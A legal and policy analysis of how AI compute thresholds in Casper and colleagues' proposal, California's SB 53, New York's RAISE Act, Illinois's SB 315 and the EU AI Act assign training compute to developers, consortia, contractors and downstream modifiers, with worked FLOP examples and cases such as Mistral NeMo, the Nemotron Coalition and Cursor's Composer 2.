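Data vendors used to add almost nothing to training compute, because people wrote the data. Artificial data does take compute, though usually not much. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a vendor that generates a trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model uses:

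2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

The vendor's compute is 0.2% of the American threshold. The developer can add it to its own total as a purchase, and the vendor remains an ordinary supplier. An outside safety evaluator may use even less, and Casper and colleagues would exempt compute used only to reduce risk.

A company that pays to license a model and then fine-tunes it is a harder case. Suppose a bank licenses a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10²¹. Because the bank paid for the model, the exemption for free resources doesn't apply, and the rule on purchases seems to add the entire 1.2 × 10²⁶ to the bank's count. Every customer that fine-tuned the model could then have a leading developer's duties, which can't be the intention. Casper and colleagues leave it to others to work out how to treat further development of models already above a threshold.

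A workable test, which the paper doesn't propose, would be whether the seller made the model for that buyer. By this test, a half-trained checkpoint that one buyer has agreed to complete is a stage in a joint project, even if it is labelled a licence in the contract, whereas a finished model that many customers license is a product.

An academic consortium fits the contract test well. If ten universities agreed to train one model and each supplied 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they would count as one developer with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Their public purpose wouldn't reduce that total. At Clark's rate, each university would have to pay about $8–11 million, so this will seldom happen, but national supercomputing centres could make it possible.

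The contract test works poorly for volunteers who pool their computers, because they seldom have an agreement with one another. One solution, which Casper and colleagues don't propose, is to treat the organiser as the only developer and have it count all the donated compute. That would work for a project such as Pluralis-8B if the organiser chooses the model and runs the software that combines the updates. If there is no organiser, a regulator could still argue that the participants acted in concert.

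### Three collaborations

Companies rarely publish their development contracts, but announcements and technical reports contain enough to try out the four tests.

The French company Mistral AI and the chip maker Nvidia released a joint model, Mistral NeMo, in July 2024. According to IT-Online's *Mistral AI, Nvidia debut new enterprise AI model* (2024), Mistral contributed its expertise in training data, and Nvidia contributed its hardware and software. The training ran on 3,072 chips in Nvidia's own cloud, and engineers from both companies worked to make it efficient. With 12 billion parameters, the model would have needed about 139 trillion training tokens to reach even the European threshold, roughly nine times as many as Llama 3 405B was trained on. Counting the companies as one developer therefore couldn't have put this model over that threshold.

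A second, larger joint project is the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA announced in March 2026 with eight AI companies, including Mistral, Cursor and Perplexity (NVIDIA, 2026). Mistral and NVIDIA plan to develop a base model together on NVIDIA's cloud. The coalition's members will contribute data, evaluations and expertise for further training, and the finished model will be open to everyone.

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It chose that model after running its own tests of how well possible base models predicted Cursor's internal code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information. It also considered how efficiently they would run. Cursor then continued the model's basic training, mostly on programming data, before using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts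 tasks and receives rewards for good solutions. In the statement that Willison quotes, Moonshot added that Cursor used Fireworks AI's platform for reinforcement learning and for running the model.

The table applies the four tests to the public facts, so a private contract could change some of the answers.

| Companies | Common control | On another's behalf | Joint development contract | Acting in concert |
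|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and Nvidia, Mistral NeMo | no sign of it | unclear, as both had their own interest in the model | probably | yes |
| Mistral and Nvidia, Nemotron base model | no sign of it | unclear, for the same reason | probably | yes |
| Other Nemotron members | no sign of it | possibly, for specific tasks | only if data and tests are enough | yes, on a broad reading |
| Cursor and Moonshot, Composer 2 | no sign of it | no | a commercial deal, but no sign of joint development | no sign of it |

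Nvidia is a chip maker, a cloud provider and a co-developer in the Nemotron project, so its type of business is little help in deciding whether it counts as a developer. If all the training takes place on its machines, there may be no compute split between companies to add up. The more likely problem is that Mistral attributes the compute to Nvidia, which ran the chips, while Nvidia attributes it to Mistral as the customer. Treating them as one developer would prevent this, but that treatment should apply only to the shared model. According to Nvidia's announcement, the partners will keep developing their own models, and nothing about the coalition justifies adding Composer's compute to Nemotron's.

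It is uncertain whether the Nemotron project will approach a threshold. The Indian Express' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* reports employees' claim that the largest model in the family will have at least a trillion parameters, which Nvidia hasn't confirmed. If a trillion-parameter model used all its parameters for every token, training would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. But Kimi K2.5 also has about a trillion parameters and uses only 32 billion of them for each token. A Nemotron model with that design would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

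The evidence suggests that Cursor chose an available product for Composer 2. Cursor picked Kimi from several candidates after Moonshot had built it, and there is no public sign that Moonshot helped plan the later training. The blog WhyOps reports that Moonshot's head of pretraining, apparently unaware of the commercial deal, publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting Kimi's licence. A blog is weak evidence, but Moonshot's head of pretraining would probably have known about a joint project.

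Counting the companies as one might not change much in practice. Because Kimi supplied only about a quarter of the compute, including it raises Cursor's own figure by a third. That would move Cursor over the American threshold only if it had used between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP itself. The effect shrinks as the second company's share of the compute grows. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% for the next version, so including the same base would add only about 18%.

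### When one company publishes its part

One company can obtain another's published checkpoint without any transaction between them. Casper and colleagues exempt free resources that others provide, partly because everybody can already use them. An open model therefore sets the minimum abilities anyone can have with no effort.

If B has no connection with A and downloads its checkpoint, B counts only its own 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This exemption makes more sense if legislators want the threshold to find companies that go well beyond what is already public. It makes less sense if they want to find powerful models, because it leaves out more than half of the compute behind B's model. Even for the first purpose, spending 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on top of a strong open model could still produce something considerably more capable than the original.

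The look-back rule for a developer's own releases stops a company from exempting its unfinished model by publishing it. Under the example period of six months, a company that publishes a base model on 1 January would have to count that model's compute towards a successor it begins on 1 May, but not towards one it begins on 1 August.

Waiting has a drawback because competitors would also benefit from better methods developed in the meantime. If those methods are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, six months of progress is equivalent to about 59% more compute (2^(6/9) ≈ 1.59). A company might instead dispute when development began. The paper's definition of development includes curating data, so a regulator could look at when the company started preparing data for the new model.

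The six-month look-back for a developer's own releases also covers a contractual partner's releases. The paper doesn't make clear whether company A's compute still counts if its contract with company B has B wait seven months before continuing to train A's model. A is a partner rather than an outsider, which suggests that its compute should count, but the six months have passed. A legislature could remove the doubt by counting the compute from every contracted hand-over, however long the interval.

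Without a contract between them, A is an outsider to B, so the compute used to train A's checkpoint does not count toward B's total. B is in the same legal position as anyone else who downloads the checkpoint, even if A's managers told B's in advance exactly what they would publish and when. Only a test for acting in concert would cover such a plan.

By taking this route, A would give everyone, including its competitors, a checkpoint that cost tens of millions of dollars, and it would have no claim on whatever B made from it. The route is most plausible for an organisation that planned to publish its model anyway, since it could time the release to suit a friendly company and lose almost nothing.

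Accepting an open licence shouldn't be enough to make a model's users its developer's partners, even though the licence is a kind of agreement. WhyOps reports that Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. If accepting that condition created a formal partnership, Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would count as one developer with every large company that built on Kimi. To count as a partnership, an agreement has to be about developing a particular new model. It also shouldn't matter much if a company pays someone to host an open model, since the model remains just as available to others.

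### Protecting suppliers and safety work

A broad definition could burden companies that have little influence on the finished model. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* warns that small drafting choices can extend a law from a handful of leading developers to nearly any business that meaningfully modifies a model. Legislators are also trying not to overburden startups and small software vendors. EPA's argument about fairness also applies here, because a data vendor can't make its customer report a safety incident.

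Companies might also avoid working together on safety if their lawyers thought they could then count as one developer. One such collaboration began in the summer of 2026, when Nvidia formed a coalition with other companies to develop and share tools for AI safety and cybersecurity, according to The Indian Express.

The worry seems exaggerated for that coalition. Companies that share safety tools are not necessarily building a model together, so there may be no compute to combine. And a company that has passed the threshold alone already has a developer's duties. The worry is more serious for vendors, testers and minor partners that contribute to one model, especially if the model passes the threshold only when a regulator counts everyone's compute.

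The rule on purchases protects most vendors, because the developer counts what it buys and the seller doesn't have to share the developer's duties. A law could also exempt minor partners, for example by imposing duties only on those that supply at least 10% of a model's compute, though Casper and colleagues don't propose such a minimum. Smaller contributions should still count toward the model's total. Otherwise, if twenty partners each supplied 5% of the compute for a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the official total would be zero. The law would also need to make at least one of the twenty responsible, perhaps whichever coordinated the training.

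Shared rights in the model are another possible limit that the paper doesn't mention. A law could treat a company as a co-developer only if it has early access to the parameters, a share of the revenue or a veto over release. That would exclude data vendors, most testers and cloud providers that charge by the hour. But this test works badly for open models. Everyone will be able to use the Nemotron base model after its release, so Mistral and Nvidia could each claim to have no special rights in it. A useful alternative test would be whether a company has a say in how to train the model.

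Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for safety work. A developer could leave out activities it undertakes only to reduce risks to society, provided they don't also make the model more capable. Their examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Companies could be tempted to describe ordinary improvements as safety work, a practice known as safetywashing. The developer would therefore have to justify each exclusion in an accounting report that auditors could check.

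Cursor's part in the Nemotron Coalition would not qualify, because it is contributing evaluation datasets to improve the models' quality and reliability for programmers. An outside laboratory that tested whether one of those models could help someone build a weapon would qualify, as long as nobody used the results to improve the model's abilities.

As written, the exemption covers activities, not the organisations that carry them out. Even if a developer excludes all of an evaluator's compute, the evaluator might still count as part of the "developer" because it has a formal agreement and testing is part of development. A legislature could fix this by stating that an organisation is not a developer if its whole contribution is exempt.

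Work that improves both safety and capability would remain hard to classify. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous advice about medicines, and the company then trains the model on the evaluator's questions. The model becomes safer but also better at medicine, so the company would have to count the extra training. The evaluator supplied only the questions, and holding it responsible for the whole model would discourage it from sharing them again.

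## How American laws attribute compute to a person

California, New York and Illinois built their frontier AI laws on much the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each law puts its duties on a "frontier developer", defined as a "person", which legally includes companies. New York and Illinois let a group of companies count as one person, while California doesn't clearly do so. The laws also differ in how closely they tie compute to the person who used it. If Company A puts 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP into a model and Company B then adds 6 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁶, a few words in each definition determine whether anyone owes duties for the model.

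### California's two readings

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A and B's joint model qualifies. But the law's duties fall on developers. The text that Counsel Stack publishes defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If only a person's own operations count, neither A nor B is a frontier developer, and nobody has to report anything about their frontier model.

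The definition of frontier model also contains a counting rule. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The rule doesn't require the developer to have done the original run itself. The definition of frontier developer refers back to this rule, so B may have to count A's run along with its own. B's total would then be 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make it a frontier developer.

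Commentators disagree about which reading is right. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks a company that fine-tunes an open model probably has to count the compute used to train that model. JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, advises companies to list the models they have fine-tuned or modified and estimate the cumulative compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative, but it is referring to the definition of the model, which isn't really in dispute.

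*More on SB 53*, an article published in the newsletter Out of Control before the bill passed, takes the opposite view. It emphasises that the person, "not someone else", must have used the compute, and concludes that companies that customise another developer's model have no duties under SB 53. A reader objected in the comments that the counting rule includes the original training run and asked why a company that fine-tunes a model could leave that run out.

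Counting only a person's own compute seems closer to the statute's words. The legislature could have left out "the person has used" if it cared only about the model's total. On this reading the counting rule still has a purpose, because it stops a company from restarting its count at zero whenever it modifies one of its own models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives this reading some support by describing a frontier developer as someone with access to the necessary compute, which is a fact about the company's own resources. But the committee was only paraphrasing, and having access to compute isn't the same as using it.

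The cumulative reading fits the law's purpose better, since a model's possible dangers don't depend on who paid for its early training. But it would create practical problems. Curl points out that Alibaba didn't disclose the compute behind its open Qwen models, so a company building on one may not know whether it has passed the threshold. He adds that Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model for customer service. Without cumulative counting, however, companies such as Cursor could offer models near the frontier with little oversight.

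As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute but restricting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. He recommends that California's Department of Technology, which he says can update the definition, adopt this approach. According to the committee's analysis, however, the department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and must do so every year from 2027.

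Even the cumulative reading would probably put the duties only on B, because A's checkpoint took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and A never intended to use more. If the companies had trained at the same time, using 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and merged their work, neither would have had a preceding model to modify, so California would have to argue that each company used the compute of the whole run.

SB 53 does combine related companies when it measures revenue. A frontier developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. The legislature evidently knew how to combine related companies but did so only for revenue, and the definition of frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates. If A owned B outright, California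 would add their revenues but, on the own-compute reading, not their compute. Under that reading, a conglomerate could divide a training run between two subsidiaries and have no frontier developer.

### Whether a Californian person can be a group

A and B could still be one developer in California if "person" included groups, but SB 53's list of definitions leaves out "person". The state's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53, apparently has no general definition either, since individual chapters supply their own. FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025) reproduces one that includes partnerships and associations, while the definition in Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 17201* adds "other organizations of persons". Each applies only to its own chapter, so neither governs SB 53.

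The code has a general rule that the singular includes the plural, which appears in Justia's *CA Bus & Prof Code § 16* (2012) and in a later listing by California Globe. Under that rule, a court could read SB 53 as covering "persons" who have trained a frontier model and have used enough compute, a description that A and B together would fit.

That argument is fairly weak. A rule about plurals lets a law apply to several people, but it doesn't show that their separate amounts of compute should be added together. It also doesn't require any tie between them, so it would combine B with a stranger whose model B had downloaded as well as with a partner. A court would have to supply the missing limit.

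If A and B set up a jointly owned company to train the model, that company would be a person and would have used the full 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 therefore covers partners who form a new company more clearly than partners who only sign a contract, even if the models are identical.

### Groups acting in concert in New York

New York copied most of California's definitions when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027. The version in Assembly bill A9449 keeps the phrase about compute that the person has used, but it also defines "person" with a long list that includes partnerships, joint ventures and any other nongovernmental organisation or "group of persons acting in concert". Law firms cite the enacted amendment as Senate bill S8828, so its wording may differ slightly from A9449.

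Under this definition, A and B can count as one person without forming a new company. If they agreed that A would begin the model and B would finish it, they are a group acting in concert, which is itself a person. The group used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a frontier model, so it is a frontier developer even if only a person's own compute counts. The same wording would also cover two subsidiaries that divided a training run on their parent's instructions.

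The result isn't certain, because the bill doesn't define "in concert". A and B could claim that they were a seller and a buyer with separate plans, and the regulator would then need evidence of a common plan. The bill authorises the state office responsible for the law to issue rules, which could explain what counts as a common plan.

If a national supercomputing centre supplied half the compute, its private partner could cite the word "nongovernmental" to argue that a group with a public member isn't a person under the law. The bill also exempts the Empire AI consortium by name, and New York's accredited colleges and universities for academic research. It doesn't specify whether an exempt partner's compute counts towards a non-exempt partner's total.

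Revenue raises a similar problem. Suppose A and B each have annual revenue of $300 million. If the group's revenue is the sum of theirs, the group has $600 million and is a large frontier developer. A and B might argue that the group is a separate person whose only revenue comes from the joint model, which could earn nothing in its first year. The two companies aren't affiliates of each other, since neither controls the other, but the state could argue that both are affiliates of the group because they control it together. The bill leaves room for dispute, but adding the revenues is the more natural reading, because a group has no income except what its members earn.

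The RAISE Act's definition of "person" appears almost word for word in an earlier bill, California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Under SB 1047, a developer was a person who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ more at a cost above $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos object that B's work wouldn't count because A's checkpoint was still below the main threshold. That holds if A and B acted independently. If they acted in concert, the group is the person that did all the training, and it passed the compute threshold. At Jack Clark's rate, the model cost $91–130 million, so it might or might not have passed the $100 million cost threshold.

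SB 1047 was also clearer about later modifications. If A had trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, B's further 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been twice the fine-tuning threshold, and B would have become a developer without any argument about whose compute it had used. SB 53, which California enacted after its governor vetoed SB 1047, is less precise on both points because it has neither a separate fine-tuning threshold nor a definition of "person".

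### The spending test that New York replaced

Before the amendment, New York's upper tier depended on spending. S6953-A, an earlier print of the original bill, defined a large developer as a person who had trained at least one frontier model with a compute cost above $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The person training the models would estimate these costs from average cloud prices.

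At Clark's rate, A's share of the joint model would cost $49–70 million and B's would cost $42–60 million. Neither company would reach $100 million alone, but they might as a group acting in concert. The test could also cover a company that took part in several joint projects. A company that paid $40 million towards each of three joint frontier models would have spent $120 million, despite paying for less than half of each.

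That version also covered distillation by treating any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. It would have covered the student of a teacher trained on 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the teacher had also cost more than $100 million. It would not have covered a teacher trained on 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or that teacher's student. The amended text omits this provision. Curl suggests that California may need to count a teacher's compute for the same reason.

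Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of the upper tier with California's revenue test. This makes it easier for companies to comply in several states, but it ties the heavier duties less closely to how much training a company does. A laboratory that spends $300 million of investors' money on training and earns $50 million from customers would now be outside the upper tier, while a retailer with large sales could be inside it after training one frontier model.

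### Illinois and the missing sentences

Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The signed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines "person" much as New York's law does, to include groups acting in concert, and adds affiliates' revenues in the same way. A and B would therefore probably be one developer in Illinois too.

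Illinois, however, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. This definition omits California's words "the person has used". Combined with the rule that counts the original run, the omission makes it easier to argue that B is a frontier developer on its own, even if A is a stranger. B could reply that "using" still refers to the computing power B itself used, but it would have less text to rely on than in California.

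The clause could also cover A, which initiated the training of what became a frontier model. That would be fair if A had planned the model with B. But if B simply downloaded A's checkpoint, the clause would make A responsible for a model it knew nothing about.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate amendment filed in May 2026, dealt with part of this problem. Under it, a company that originally trained a frontier model would not have counted as the developer of a version that an "unaffiliated person" created by modifying it. The modifier would have counted as the developer if it met the definition with respect to the new version. The definitions Illinois enacted include neither provision. *Out of Control* had proposed similar protection for original developers in California.

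The omitted sentences wouldn't have settled A and B's case, because they concern changes to an existing frontier model and A's checkpoint wasn't one. They would have mattered if A had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Since "affiliate" depends on control, B would then have counted as unaffiliated even if it was A's contractual partner, and A could have used the exclusion to avoid responsibility for a version it had helped plan. Leaving the sentences out avoids that gap but gives less protection to developers whose models strangers modify.

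The results depend on whether A and B have a contract to build the model or B merely continues from a checkpoint that A published for its own reasons:

| Text | A and B have a joint contract | B downloads A's checkpoint, with no common plan |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | probably one developer, if the model cost over $100 million | no developer |
| SB 53, California | none if only own compute counts; B if the count is cumulative | same as with a contract |
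| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | probably one developer | none if only own compute counts; B if the count is cumulative |
| SB 315, Illinois | probably one developer | arguably B |

### A small laboratory with a rich partner

The revenue test can give odd results even when a law clearly identifies a frontier developer. Suppose a laboratory with $40 million in annual revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its partner, a company with $20 billion in revenue, owns 20% of the laboratory but doesn't control it. The partner supplies the chips and helps decide what to build.

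If the laboratory does all the training, it has used more than 10²⁶ operations itself, so it is a frontier developer under California law. But it isn't a large frontier developer, because the partner isn't an affiliate and the partner's revenue doesn't count. The laboratory has to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks or summarise its risk assessments, though the partner would have to do both if it had trained the same model alone.

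When two companies divide the training, their duties can depend on which one finishes the model. Suppose the laboratory uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the partner finishes the model with 4 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. If only a company's own compute counts, neither is a frontier developer under California's law. If the count is cumulative, the partner is the developer and has the heavier duties because of its revenue. If the partner goes first and the laboratory finishes, the laboratory is the developer and has only the lighter duties.

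New York and Illinois have a stronger case when both companies train the model, because a group acting in concert counts as one person. If the law adds the companies' revenues, the total is $20.04 billion. If the partner supplies only chips and advice, the laboratory can argue that it trained the model alone and is a small frontier developer. The definitions don't specify whether a group takes precedence over a member that also qualifies by itself. The state would have a stronger case against this partner than against an ordinary cloud provider, because the partner helped decide what to build.

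The two companies could also form a new company and each own half. A new company has no revenue from the previous year, so whether it is large depends on whether either owner controls it. The state definitions of "affiliate" don't define control. A test like the Commerce Department's 50% ownership rule would count both owners as controlling it, while the EPA's test might count neither if each could only block the other's decisions.

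The California committee's analysis justifies the two tiers on the grounds that large developers have more resources. That makes sense for a small company working alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring a rich partner that helps build the model. *Out of Control* warns that revenue thresholds can favour large buyers that outsource the regulated work to smaller, exempt companies. A legislature could largely prevent this by adding together the revenues of everyone who jointly develops the model, whether or not one controls another.

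### The federal position

Federal law had not settled these questions when Illinois acted. Springfield Business Journal quotes Governor J.B. Pritzker as saying in July 2026 that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. Pritzker was promoting his own bill, but the newspaper also describes the state laws as a substitute for federal regulation. The federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations had lapsed with President Biden's order. The Commerce Department's ownership rule attributes one company's status to another, but for export controls rather than training compute. A and B therefore had no federal definition of developer to use instead of the state ones.

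The New York and Illinois laws allow for a future federal standard. New York's office may designate a federal law whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then satisfy the state's reporting rules by following the federal ones. Illinois has a similar arrangement covering its whole act, but only if the federal law also requires outside audits.

If such a federal law counted each company separately, it might not bind A or B. Being exempt still wouldn't satisfy New York, because the state requires a developer to meet the requirements "imposed or stated by" the federal law. Unless Congress overrode it, New York's broader definition of "person" would still determine whether they were a developer.

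## How the EU AI Act treats consortia, contractors and modifiers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of who supplied the compute. The model's provider then bears the heavier duties. Partners can't argue, as they might in California, that none of them crossed the threshold alone. They could still avoid the duties if no one counted as the provider of the finished model, so the hard cases in Europe are mostly about who the provider is.

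A and B, with 7 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would each pass the European threshold on their own training. The European rules are easier to test with smaller companies. Suppose instead that A trains a checkpoint with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and B continues training it with another 2.9 × 10²⁴:

9 × 10²⁴ + 2.9 × 10²⁴ = 1.19 × 10²⁵

The finished model is 19% over the threshold, although each company's own compute is below it.

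### Who the provider is

Under the Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not it charges for the model. Public authorities can be providers, so a government supercomputing centre couldn't claim, as it might in New York, that the definition excludes public bodies.

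In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission applies this definition to several arrangements. If company A has a contractor, B, develop a model on its behalf and then markets the model, A is the provider. If A instead hired three contractors that each stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, all their training compute would still count toward the total for A's model.

When a consortium has different organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the guidelines usually treat the consortium's coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider in some cases. If ten universities each put 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP into a joint model, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, the coordinator would normally have the systemic-risk duties, even if it had done only a tenth of the training. A regulator would have to prove only that one of the universities coordinated the project,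 not that they were all one developer. The same approach would suit a volunteer project with a clear organiser.

The guidelines' approach works less well for two companies that deal with each other as equals. The guidelines don't define a consortium or a coordinator, or specify whether the members need a written agreement. If neither company leads, the regulator has to use the Act's definition of a provider and check whose name is on the product. If each partner sold the joint model under its own brand, both would probably be providers, and the model's full training compute would count for each. For the Nemotron base model that Mistral and Nvidia are planning, much would depend on whether one or both of them release it.

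No one is a provider until a model reaches the EU market, but the Commission interprets this condition broadly. A company that never releases a model can still count as having placed it on the market if it uses the model internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and a provider that learns its model will pass the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. Partners who plan the whole project together can make that estimate easily, but if A knows nothing of B's plans, its honest estimate is 9 × 10²⁴.

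### Later training and the one-third criterion

The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, which begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. Any later training by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, belongs to that model, whether before or after release. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, states that such work never creates a new model. A provider therefore can't restart its compute count by giving an improved version a new name.

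The Commission has a different rule for a downstream modifier, a company that changes someone else's model and isn't acting for the original provider. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when that has happened, the Commission uses compute:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

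The limit depends on the size of the original model because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would make it easier to become a provider by modifying a large model than a small one. But the guidelines cite no experiments to support the choice of one third, only the Commission's expectation that this much training will change a model significantly.

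Under this criterion, a bank that fine-tunes a licensed model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP remains an ordinary customer, because it would need to use more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to become a provider. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it thought few modifications would reach one third of the original model's training compute.

Cursor is probably the provider of Composer 2 if it offers the model in the EU, since it used about three times as much compute to modify Kimi K2.5 as had gone into the original model. Their combined compute would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if Kimi K2.5's share was more than 2.5 × 10²⁴, which corresponds to about 13 trillion training tokens at 32 billion parameters per token.

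If a modifier can't reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model carries systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission starts to regard models as general-purpose at roughly 10²³ FLOP.

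The lower limit is severe. In the example, B's 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be 87 times that limit, and B would become a provider only because it didn't know A's training compute. If A told B the figure, B's limit would rise to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and B would be just below it. A company that isn't working with A is less likely than a partner to learn the figure. This is especially true if A's model is open, because providers of qualifying open models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to supply technical documentation to the companies that build on them. B could often estimate the figure with the 6PD formula, but only if it knew how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it was trained on.

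### A checkpoint just below the threshold

Who is responsible for the 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP model depends on how A and B are connected. If B trains on A's behalf, B's work is part of A's model, and A is the provider of a model above the threshold. If B commissioned A's checkpoint and sells the result, B is the provider of a model with the same total compute. If both companies did the work for a consortium, its coordinator is probably responsible.

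| Relationship | B's compute | Likely provider of the finished model | Total that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B works on A's behalf | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | A | 1.19 × 10²⁵ |
| A worked on B's behalf | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | B | 1.19 × 10²⁵ |
| Independent, and B knows A's figure | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | nobody, on the one-third criterion | 1.19 × 10²⁵, but with no provider |
| Independent, and B can't find out or estimate A's figure | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | B | B can't calculate it |
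| Independent, and B knows A's figure | 4 × 10²⁴ | B | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

If the companies are independent and A supplied its checkpoint on the EU market, A is the provider of that checkpoint. Training the checkpoint took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so A has only the ordinary duties. B used less than the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that would make it a provider. The finished model has passed the threshold, but nobody seems to have the heavier duties for it.

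The Commission could still try to hold B responsible. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. B's training is only about 3% short of that figure, and the last 3% is unlikely to change a model much. If B had added an important new ability, the Commission could reasonably call it the provider. B also nearly fits the Act's wording, since it helped develop a model and sells it under its own name. The case against A is much weaker, because A would be answering for training that it neither did nor ordered.

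B's position could also change if A had clearly ruled out any use of its model in the EU and were based outside it. Under the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. B's own training would then arguably be further development by the provider, and the full 1.19 × 10²⁵ would count.

Suppose B is independent but uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is more than a third of A's figure, so B is the provider of a new model. B must include the compute behind the weights (parameters) it inherited when determining whether the new model carries systemic risk, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵. B therefore has the systemic-risk duties, although it did less than a third of the training. The guidelines include no example in which the original model was below the threshold, but this result follows from their rule on inherited weights.

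Casper and colleagues would reach a different result if A had published its checkpoint and had no agreement with B, because their exemption for free resources would have B count only its own 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European approach is better at finding powerful models, but it requires B to find out how much compute an unrelated company used.

### How large the gap is

The gap is fairly small for two independent companies. B's addition has to stay within a third of A's compute, and A has to stay within 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid the heavier duties itself. The total therefore can't exceed 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it passes the threshold only if A used more than 7.5 × 10²⁴. The order of training also matters. If B trained first with 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and A finished with 9 × 10²⁴, A would have used about three times as much compute as B and would be the provider of the whole model.

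A longer chain of companies could go further. If four independent companies continued the training one after another, each with 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be:

9 × 10²⁴ + 4 × (2.9 × 10²⁴) = 2.06 × 10²⁵

None of the four would have exceeded a third of A's compute. The guidelines don't specify whether the third company should compare its compute with that used for A's checkpoint or with the larger total used for the version it received. The second reading would let each company add more compute than the last. But unrelated companies are unlikely to form such a sequence by accident, and if they had arranged it, a regulator could argue that they were a consortium.

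The one-third criterion also uses a narrower count than the threshold does. For a model without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. If 10²⁴ of A's 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP went into generating synthetic training data, the original figure for B's comparison would be 8 × 10²⁴, and a third of that is about 2.7 × 10²⁴. B's 2.9 × 10²⁴ would now be enough to make it a provider. To check whether its new model carried systemic risk, B would have to add the compute for data generation back, assuming the data weren't public, for a total of 1.19 × 10²⁵. B's duties can therefore depend on how A used its compute, even if the combined total stays the same.

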